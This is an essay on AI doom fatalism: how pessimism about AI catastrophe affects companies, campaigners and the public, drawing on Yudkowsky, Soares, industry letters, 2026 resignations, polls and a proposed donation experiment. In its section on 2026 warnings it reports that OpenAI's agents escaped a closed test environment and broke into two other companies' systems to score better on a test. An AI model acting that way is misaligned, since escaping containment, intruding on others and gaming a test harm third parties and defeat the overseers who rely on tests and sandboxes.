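Fatalism about the technology can also justify building it. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has described its strategy as a bet that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the forefront than to leave the field to others. A fatalist of this kind may work extremely hard on the technology she fears.

Her reasoning is sometimes sound. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if a careless company reaches superintelligence first and 15% if a careful one does. A careful company that joins the race with a one-in-three chance of winning would then cut the risk by a third of 15 points, or 5 points on average. But its entry may make its rivals hurry. If their haste adds more than 5 points to the risk, the careful company would do more good by staying out. It can ignore this added risk only if nothing it does affects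 how fast its rivals go, which is what a fatalist about AI assumes.

Managers could use fatalism about an AI catastrophe as a reason to continue risky work. In "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky imagined a company that finds signs that its system may be planning to kill people. Its managers carry on anyway, partly because rivals are close behind and partly because they think nobody can do anything if the gloomy prophecies are true.

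The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), accuses the AI industry of treating technical progress as a law of nature. Unlike Grace, he thinks the industry largely created the extinction story. People can evidently object to the claim that AI is unstoppable without fearing that it will kill everyone.

### Doom if anyone builds it

Yudkowsky later changed his mind about politics more than about the danger. In March 2023 he called in Time magazine for a worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs. He said in an interview that he had assumed the idea had no popular support until friends told him that people outside the technology industry were quite open to it. His organisation moved in the same direction. In its April newsletter, MIRI (2024) reported that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time but relatively more hopeful that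 governments would agree to halt frontier AI development, and that its new priority was public communication and policy. The antinuclear activists of the 1980s had similarly combined pessimism with faith in politics.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will kill everyone. A reader could accept this and still expect humanity to be fine, because perhaps nobody will build one. Arc Magazine reports that Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5% and Soares above 95%, and that they want a worldwide, indefinite ban on frontier AI research. They don't want the ban to be permanent, because they think people might one day learn to build a benevolent superintelligence.

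The demand for a ban follows naturally from such a high estimate. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 95% if somebody builds a superintelligence and negligible if a ban prevents it, and that a ban has a one-in-five chance of succeeding. The overall chance of catastrophe is then

0.8 × 95% = 76%.

If building a superintelligence carried a 95% risk of doom, a campaign that made a ban one percentage point more likely would cut the overall risk by 0.95 points. If the risk were 5%, the same campaign would cut it by 0.05 points. Campaigning for a ban is therefore more worthwhile if building a superintelligence would almost certainly lead to doom.

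However, Yudkowsky's 99.5% could be his overall estimate. If so, he gives humanity at most one chance in 200 of escaping by any route, including a ban, and he must be campaigning because the stakes are enormous or because he hopes he is wrong. Readers could also become more fatalistic than he and Soares intend. Someone who accepts that building a superintelligence would kill everyone, and who already believes that nobody can stop companies from building one, will conclude that nobody can prevent the catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares think companies can be stopped, but much of their audience may not.

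### Pensions and campaigns

In August 2025 Soares told Matteo Wong of The Atlantic that he doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research and advocacy group Center for AI Safety, gave a similar reason. He expects AI to have automated everything by the time he could draw a pension, if humans still exist. Yet both continued to work against the danger. Soares thought it was too late for adequate technical safeguards, but a month later he and Yudkowsky published a book calling for a halt.

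Someone who thinks disaster is likely can consistently decide not to save for retirement and still campaign to prevent it, because campaigning is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster enough. Hendrycks's decision not to save is weaker evidence of pessimism, because a fully automated economy might make savings unnecessary even if it went well.

Some critics doubt that people with high estimates of AI doom are really afraid. Velcro City's *the cozy catastrophists of cosplay doomerism*, a blog post, accuses comfortable doomers of performing a fear they don't feel, and contrasts them with people who turn up at town meetings to stop data centres. But living comfortably is a poor test of what someone believes. Many Americans in the 1980s thought nuclear war quite possible and still lived normally. People who expect doom also have a reason to keep their pensions, since giving them up would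 leave them much poorer if the world survives.

### The warnings of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies to score better on a test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had long favoured rapid progress. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he now said that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

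A week later, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list of signers, lists 1,134 people who signed on the first day, 267 of them anonymously. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing frontier AI. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and a policy expert who had talked to many of them told Nolan that they didn't want a pause.

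The people in the industry who signed the letter face the problem of the eleven AI companies, each of which achieves almost nothing by abstaining alone. In the text, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They wanted a way for companies to slow down together and check that the others were doing so, whereas a fatalist might conclude from the same pressure that a slowdown is impossible.

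Signing a letter is weak evidence of commitment because it takes a minute, and the signers still worked for the companies whose progress worried them. They also disagreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, so their signatures don't show that they shared a high p(doom).

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Coxon's post received over 100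 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a very similar one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024.

Coxon left the industry to warn people about it, while Hubinger was leading a team that works on reducing the risk when he made his estimate. Neither had given up in the way that critics of doomism describe. Hubinger's estimate is not strictly pessimistic, because someone who puts the chance of extinction a little above 10% thinks humanity will probably survive.

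Politicians did not respond with despair either. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a British MP had proposed a ban on developing models that are out of control. Coxon's warning may not have prompted these responses. Lichtenberg thinks the warning spread partly because many Americans were already angry about data centres.

Amodei also called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block dangerous training runs. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. His proposals make sense only if he believes governments can influence how AI develops,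 and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that powerful AI is coming regardless.

### Signs of giving up

Yudkowsky is one of the clearest examples of a person doing less as his hopes fall. In "Death with Dignity" he wrote that he had worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when he thought humanity's chances were around 50%. Now that they looked far worse, he was taking some time off and trying "a little less hard". He had a principled reason, since he believed effort does the most good when the odds are close to even. But he had also exhausted himself, and the two explanations are hard to separate. He did not withdraw for good, and his book came out three years later.

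Other people argue for withdrawal. One commenter in an online discussion of AI advised readers to walk away, arguing that nobody can do anything about technological progress. Though fatalistic about the technology, he still suggested that they plan their lives around its effects, as they would avoid building a house on land that will flood in thirty years.

Leaving an AI company is poor evidence that someone has given up on preventing a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. After leaving OpenAI, Jan Leike joined Anthropic to continue his safety research, and Ilya Sutskever, who left the same month, founded a company to build a safe superintelligence. Mrinank Sharma's case is less clear. When he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, he warned that "the world is in peril" and said he hoped to study poetry, which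 might mean he had given up but could have other explanations.

Some people may also lose interest because they start to doubt the danger. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) suggested that people worried about AI should reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 felt much the same as in 2025. He compared the constant warnings to a sound that seems to rise in pitch forever but is actually looping. A campaigner who took his advice would do less because she no longer believed the forecasts, which is closer to denial than to fatalism.

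Nobody seems to have counted how many people have left safety work because they thought it was hopeless, or joined an AI company because they thought the outcome was settled. The second group would be harder to identify, because a high salary also gives an engineer a motive to believe that refusing the job would make no difference.

### Critics of AI doom talk

The psychologist Steven Pinker comes closest to claiming that talk of AI doom makes people give up. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write a scenario in which AI exterminates humanity, challenged him to a debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* and called most doomer scenarios "preposterous". The letter ran under a line warning that doomerism "may be counterproductive".

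In his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker asked why anyone should give up fossil fuels or press governments to change their nuclear policies if humanity is doomed anyway. He later described the passage as being about "fatalism and its dangers" (Pinker (2019), in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*). He cited the signs of resignation in Randle and Eckersley's survey, but most respondents who expected human extinction also wanted humanity to transform its way of life.

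Mann fears that people will stop fighting a real threat. Pinker has little reason to share that fear about AI, because he doubts that it will exterminate anyone. He fears that a general sense of doom will make people neglect other problems. To test this, researchers would have to find out whether people who become alarmed about AI then do less about, say, nuclear weapons.

In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, published in November 2026, Pinker distinguished AI safety from AI doom. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, reports that Pinker dismissed such figures as "moods with decimal points", but that both men want governments to regulate AI rather than ban it. So someone can reject forecasts of extinction and still support safety measures, and Alexander's high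 estimate hasn't made him think regulation is futile.

Alexander (2026) replied to Pinker in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, arguing mainly that the danger is real. Each generation of AI has been more intelligent than the last, and he sees no good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human level. Freitas-Groff (2018) had earlier addressed Pinker's complaint that worrying about AI wastes resources. In *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, he argued that whether it is a waste depends on whether AI is a serious risk, which is the question in dispute. The same reasoning applies to the psychological harm of warnings, which may be worth accepting if the warnings are true.

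Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, uses the term "existential mood" in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (2026) for a society's shared sense of how possible, likely, near or inevitable extinction is. In the 1850s, for example, physicists realised that the Earth would one day become uninhabitable, and a sense of inevitable doom spread among intellectuals. Torres's historical evidence concerns what people believed and felt, and leaves open whether they did less as a result. Bertrand Russell, whom Torres quotes on the coming death of the solar system, later campaigned against nuclear weapons and went to prison for it at 89, but a catastrophe billions of years away gives people little reason to neglect the present anyway.

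Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, makes almost the opposite charge to Pinker's. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), he argues that warnings of extinction draw people and investors towards AI by advertising its power, since a technology that could end civilisation could surely handle routine tasks such as answering emails. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, similarly describes a campaign by billionaires to profit from panic, and notes that Coxon had reportedly worked at Anthropic for only about six weeks, or a few months at most.

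Serazio's evidence doesn't test this idea. He studied more than seventy television advertisements for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency, which suggests that companies sell AI to the public by making it look helpful. To show that warnings of doom help sell AI, he would need evidence that people who hear them become keener to use it or invest in it. Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and he had resigned from the company that would supposedly benefit. Serazio accepts that the risks may be real and that the people who warn of them may not intend to advertise anything. His argument is more plausible for Amodei, whose company hopes to sell shares to the public, but a chief executive can be both sincere and self-interested.

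None of these critics has shown that AI doom talk makes people disengage, but its defenders can't refute the charge by pointing to Soares or Coxon. Neither a few prominent cases nor interviews with marchers can show how common such persistence is, and the prominent cases show even less about how the audience responds. The people who issue these warnings also have unusual power to act on them. Amodei can delay a model, Hubinger can direct research and Coxon could attract attention by leaving. A schoolteacher who reads Coxon's post can do none of these things, but she can vote, write to a politician or join a campaign. Whether she does will probably depend on whether she thinks people like her can influence what AI companies do.

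## What polls and experiments show about the public and AI doom

If warnings about AI make members of the public give up, those people will mostly stop writing letters, giving money and backing laws. Pollsters have often asked the public how dangerous AI is, but seldom whether anyone can do anything about it.

### How many people expect AI to destroy humanity

In an October 2025 poll of American adults, 53% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would someday destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely that AI would someday become too advanced for humans to control (Yahoo/YouGov, 2025).

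Other answers in the same poll suggest that many of these people had no settled view. Only 47% thought AI's effect on humanity would be mostly negative, so at least 6% of respondents thought AI would probably destroy humanity but did not call its effect mostly negative. Another 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least

61% + 63% − 100% = 24%

must therefore have thought it likely both that AI would never surpass human intelligence and that it would become too intellectually advanced to control. The published answers to these questions include no "not sure", so people who had never thought about the matter apparently had to pick a side.

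People sound less gloomy when they give a number. The research group AI Impacts asked about 570 Americans how likely very advanced AI was to drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. The average answer was 24% and the median was 11%. People gave much lower figures when they chose from a set of ranges.

Polls from 2026 vary just as widely. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a mid-September poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of that outcome. SmarterArticles'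 *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, gives more detail on a Politico poll from those days and reports the exact share as 63%, with 17% calling the risk almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate.

| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% |
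| Politico, September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | I am concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The last two figures are shares of people concerned about extinction, not of people who expect it. Someone who puts the chance at 5% may well be concerned, and would be right to be.

In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 adults about AI ending the human race, and 46% were at least somewhat concerned, though at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. Concern has since become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that it rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

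### Do people think anyone can stop it?

In a survey Pew published in April 2025, about six in ten Americans said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and a little over half wanted more control. This is weak evidence of fatalism about extinction, because someone can have little control over whether a bank uses AI to assess their loan application and still be optimistic about humanity's future.

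In the same survey, about six in ten respondents had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, yet a majority worried more that it would do too little than too much. This resembles the constructive doubt in the climate surveys, since people can want the government to act while doubting that it will do so competently.

By September 2026 most Americans wanted AI companies to change course. Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options for the pace of development. It found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% would also require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed them down. The people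 who feared for human survival and the people who wanted standards must overlap by at least

73% + 86% − 100% = 59%,

so at least four-fifths of those who were concerned supported a remedy. Even a fatalist might say yes to a pollster. But if alarm about AI usually destroyed support for policy, this overlap should have been much smaller.

None of these polls breaks down people's p(doom) by whether they think anyone can prevent the catastrophe, so they can't show how many Americans are doomers about AI in the strict sense, or whether doomers support policy less than other equally worried people.

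### Perceived risk and support for regulation

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) came closest to asking both questions in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, which used a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. The survey measured perceived risk by how far respondents agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and that it might harm them personally, other Americans and future generations. Respondents also answered questions about slowing AI development, through public campaigns or government regulation, and about banning the most advanced forms of AI, such as AI smarter than humans.

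People who saw more risk wanted much more regulation. After adjustment for demographics and for trust in government, AI companies and AI itself, people who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived risk scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for slowing AI (about 0.76 points on a seven-point scale) and 0.59 higher on support for bans (about 0.96 points). People with more fatalistic doubt about the climate supported policy less, but that association was only about half as strong.

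The figures probably exaggerate the link between perceived risk and support for restricting AI. The questions about risk and bans were all statements to agree or disagree with, and some people tend to agree with whatever they read. The measure of support for slowing AI partly corrects for this because it included a statement against regulation, and its link with risk was weaker. Extinction was only one of the four risks, and the one people found least likely, so someone might want a ban because they fear for their job or privacy. A survey taken at one time also can't show that fear came before support for regulation.

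Bullock and colleagues also asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI and whether they can enforce regulations effectively. Someone who answers no to both is fatalistic about government action, though not necessarily about other ways of preventing a catastrophe. But the paper averages these two answers with one about how much people trust governments, which is a different attitude.

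The published figures still make it possible to estimate how the two questions about power relate to support for slowing AI. The average of all three had a correlation of −0.05 with that support, and trust alone had a correlation of −0.28. Suppose the two questions about power each had the same correlation, *r*. Multiplying each correlation by the standard deviation of its measure puts them on a common scale, on which the three questions must add up to three times their average:

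3 × (−0.05 × 1.56) = (−0.28 × 1.77) + *r*(1.82 + 2.47).

This gives a correlation of about *r* = 0.06, so people who doubted that governments could regulate AI wanted to slow it down almost as much as people who thought governments could.

That is modest evidence against the idea that fatalism undermines policy support. But it applies to the whole sample, including many people who weren't afraid of AI, and doubt about government might matter more to someone who expects extinction. The data are public, so a researcher could check by comparing people who expect extinction but disagree about whether governments have the power to regulate AI.

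Public support for some AI policies may not depend on fear. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that people supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The policies tested included a compulsory "kill switch" for use in a crisis and stronger export controls on AI chips. This doesn't contradict Bullock and colleagues, because worried people may still support a kill switch more strongly than unworried people do. But if most people want such measures for reasons other than fear of catastrophe, fatalism about extinction can do less to reduce support for them. In the same tests, warnings from the heads of AI companies persuaded liberals fairly well but did not persuade conservatives.

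In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed interviews with 1,506 people in Germany in 2023. They found that support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on people's political leaning and on whether they thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate.

People can agree with a policy without caring much about it. In the poll by The Argument, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. About 27% thought AI would probably cause extinction, but 25% thought so and did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of voters who expected extinction put AI in their top two (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5% of other voters (4 ÷ 73). Rounding makes both figures rough, but expecting extinction seems to have made little difference to whether voters prioritized AI.

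The headline's explanation is that these voters "don't care", but they might instead be resigned, or find rent and health care more pressing. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. He may be right, but the poll had no question about why they ranked AI so low.

### What warnings do to people who hear them

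In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a common complaint closely related to Pinker's worry, that stories about extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of present harms or as beneficial.

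The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more. In a summary quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Hoes gave bias, misinformation and job loss as examples of these harms. The result counts against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry, so that fear of extinction must displace other worries. It doesn't show whether anyone did more or less about either problem.

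UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment that political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran on 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 and 2060 respectively, while a fourth group received no date. All participants then said when they expected their own and other people's jobs to be automated, how worried they were about losing work, and whether they supported responses such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

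Shorter timelines raised worry slightly but did not significantly change views on government safety nets. But only the most distant date, 2060, raised worry by a statistically significant amount compared with giving no date. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found that date more believable than a warning of imminent disruption. If so, the experiment mostly shows that people discount forecasts they find far-fetched, and it provides little evidence of how they would react to a forecast they believed.

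The forecasts in this experiment neither motivated people nor made them give up. But they were about jobs rather than survival, and a worker who expects to lose her job to AI has an obvious personal reason to want a safety net, which someone who expects AI to kill her lacks.

AI Impacts tested arguments that AI might cause human extinction. It showed each participant one of eleven texts and asked for their p(doom) before and after reading it. Ten texts argued that AI might threaten humanity, for example because it might act faster than people can respond. The eleventh, a control, argued that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

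At first the texts appeared to reassure people. When they included counterarguments, 21 people lowered their p(doom), 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Without counterarguments, in the main round of about 500 people, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and the average rose by only 1.3 percentage points. The text that cited expert opinion did worst, possibly because the experts' typical estimate of about 5% was lower than many readers' own. Participants also rated the text about music as one of the three most compelling, which makes their ratings hard to trust.

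The survey was small and informal, but it suggests that researchers can't assume a message about extinction makes its readers more pessimistic, because some will become less so.

An hour of argument had a larger effect on people's views than a paragraph did. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026 about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Kestin, who teaches physics there, questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the same questions before and after the event.

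| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median p(doom) | 50% | 70% |
| Average p(doom) | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| AI extinction risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agreed that it should | 73% | 85% |

The median rose by 20 points largely because of how Kestin and Soares recorded the answers. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and each range counted as its midpoint, so the median can jump 20 points when only a few people move up one range. The average rose by about six points, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Those who had heard only a little about the subject moved most. Nine of these 15 people raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

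The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they were not representative of the general public. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this, and also that attendees may have felt some pressure to report higher estimates after the talk. The study had no comparison group, and Soares was studying the effect of his own lecture.

Still, fear and the desire for action rose together in the survey, which would be surprising if the talk had left people resigned. The question's wording also makes resignation less likely. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so their answers were conditional forecasts. An attendee who answered 70% may have thought a treaty would cut the risk to almost nothing. But the survey didn't measure action, and agreeing that something should be a global priority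 takes little effort. Counting signatures on a petition at the event would have been more useful.

Some campaigners think messages about extinction have not led to sustained mobilisation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, makes this argument and recommends talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. It suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see how the story relates to their own lives. It does not attribute the problem to fatalism. Such people may do as little as a doomer, but telling them that the catastrophe is preventable won't help much if they have stopped listening.

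### September 2026 as a natural experiment

In September 2026, Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought the extinction warning to far more people than any laboratory experiment reaches. The resignation may therefore serve as a natural experiment, an event that changes what people hear without a researcher arranging it. If doom talk makes people give up, support for regulation and participation in campaigns should have fallen afterwards.

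Support for regulation was high afterwards. Besides the Quinnipiac University Poll figures, the Politico poll found 48% in favour of pausing AI development and 31% in favour of carrying on, according to SmarterArticles. It is harder to tell whether support had changed, because the September polls asked different questions from earlier ones. Politico's 63%, for example, is not comparable with Yahoo/YouGov's 53%. Quinnipiac did repeat one question, whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and 53% said more harm, little different from March.

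Worry about AI was already rising before anyone had heard of Coxon. McClain and Park (2026) described a steady increase in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% of Americans held that view in February. A rise between spring and autumn might therefore have happened without him.

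Other events that month could also have changed people's minds. Amodei called for a slowdown four days after Coxon's resignation. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction and later called such fears a hoax. His statements may help explain a partisan gap. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence five days before Coxon resigned, so the announcement was not a response to his resignation.

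People's actions matter more than their poll answers. The blog SmarterArticles claims that nobody acted after the resignation. Its most vivid evidence is a march through London that drew about 300 people, but the march took place in February, more than six months before the resignation, so it can't show how people responded. PauseAI, one of the organisers, called it the largest AI safety protest ever. The blog also points out that AI was missing from a list of national worries that Gallup published in March, but respondents couldn't have chosen AI because it wasn't among the 16 topics Gallup asked about.

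A proper test would use weekly figures for donations to groups such as PauseAI, new memberships, and letters and calls to legislators, from several months before the resignation to several months after. Without these figures, we can only guess whether the resignation moved people to act. Researchers would also need the same figures for groups that campaign on other issues, because the US midterm elections were approaching and political donations usually rise before an election.

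A group's membership can grow even while some members give up. If 3,000 people joined in September and 1,000 existing members left because they thought the cause was hopeless, membership would still grow by 2,000. The group would have to count departures separately to detect the loss.

Opposition to data centres is a poor substitute for these figures. Americans had begun to turn against data centres well before September. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of mostly the same people, in February–March and June–July:

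| | February–March | June–July |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% |
| Think the government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% |
| Expect AI's effect on the country to be negative | 42% | 39% |

Only the first change was statistically significant. Opposition to data centres rose by 12 points while general gloom about AI stayed level or fell slightly, so fear of extinction probably didn't cause the increase. Opponents had more ordinary complaints. Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026) describes a March poll in which 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% citing water use.

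The campaigns against data centres show that Americans will act over AI. According to one count reported by Lichtenberg, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. A resident who dislikes a planned data centre knows which council will decide on it, can go to the meeting and may well win, but someone who fears superintelligence has no similar meeting to attend. This difference fits the view that people act when they think action will work. However, the resident also wants to keep her electricity bill down, and these examples don't show which motive leads her to act.

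### The missing experiment

To test whether AI doom talk makes people give up, researchers would need to vary the chance of catastrophe separately from whether anyone can prevent it. They could randomly give each participant one of four short texts:

| | People can prevent it | Nobody can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| High p(doom) | The chance is 50%, but strict laws would cut it to 5% | The chance is 50%, with or without laws |
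| Low p(doom) | The chance is 5%, but strict laws would cut it to 0.5% | The chance is 5%, with or without laws |

A fifth group would read an unrelated text of the same length. Attributing each view to researchers who hold it would avoid deceiving participants. Akesson and colleagues did something similar with COVID-19 by quoting two real but conflicting estimates.

The main outcome should require people to give something up. Each participant could receive $5 and choose how much of it to give to a group that campaigns for AI laws. The researchers could also offer to deliver a letter to the participant's representative, as Goldwert and colleagues did for climate change. Including a second charity, such as a food bank, would help the researchers interpret the results. If hopeless readers give less to the campaign but more to the food bank, they have given up on AI but not on helping people.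 If they give less to both, the text may simply have made them miserable or selfish.

Let A be the share of a group that gives money to the campaign. Two comparisons would answer the two questions that critics of doom talk usually run together:

effect of alarm = A(high, can prevent) − A(low, can prevent)

effect of hopelessness = A(high, nobody can) − A(high, can prevent)

If warnings of a high p(doom) are demoralising, alarm should have a negative effect. If alarm has no effect or a positive one, but hopelessness has a negative effect, then Yudkowsky could keep saying that catastrophe is very likely without harming the cause, as long as his readers believed a ban could work. If hopelessness has no effect either, critics of doomism are worrying about the wrong thing.

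The low-risk texts also help distinguish dread from futility. Readers who are told that nobody can prevent a risk have no more reason to donate if the risk is 5% than if it is 50%. If those told 50% give much less than those told 5%, they are probably reacting to dread rather than futility.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose about 30% of people donate, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of four percentage points between two groups. The usual formula for the size of each group is

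*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.04² ≈ 2,060.

Five groups of that size come to about 10,300 people, roughly as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Testing whether hopelessness matters more at a high p(doom) than at a low one would take about twice as many people per group, because the test compares two differences, each with its own error.

The greater difficulty is getting people to believe the texts. AI Impacts' arguments moved the average p(doom) by about one percentage point, and an hour with Soares moved it by six. Suppose the hopeless text persuades only a tenth of its readers that nobody can prevent a catastrophe. Even if all of them then refuse to donate, donations will fall by just three percentage points (0.1 × 30%), and the experiment could easily miss a powerful effect on true doomers. The researchers should measure how much each text changes beliefs, preferably in a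 separate sample so that the questions don't influence donations.

Researchers would also have to decide when to tell participants that many experts disagree with what they read. It seems decent to tell them at once, especially those who have just read that they may die and that nobody can help. But resignation may take weeks to develop, and an immediate correction would prevent researchers from observing it. A sensible compromise would be to correct the texts immediately and use repeated surveys, without any experimental message, to follow people who become fatalistic on their own.

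Finally, few people in a national sample would ever have done anything about AI, so the study would mostly show whether doom talk keeps people from getting involved. To find out whether it makes people who are already active quit, the researchers would also need to recruit from campaign groups' mailing lists.
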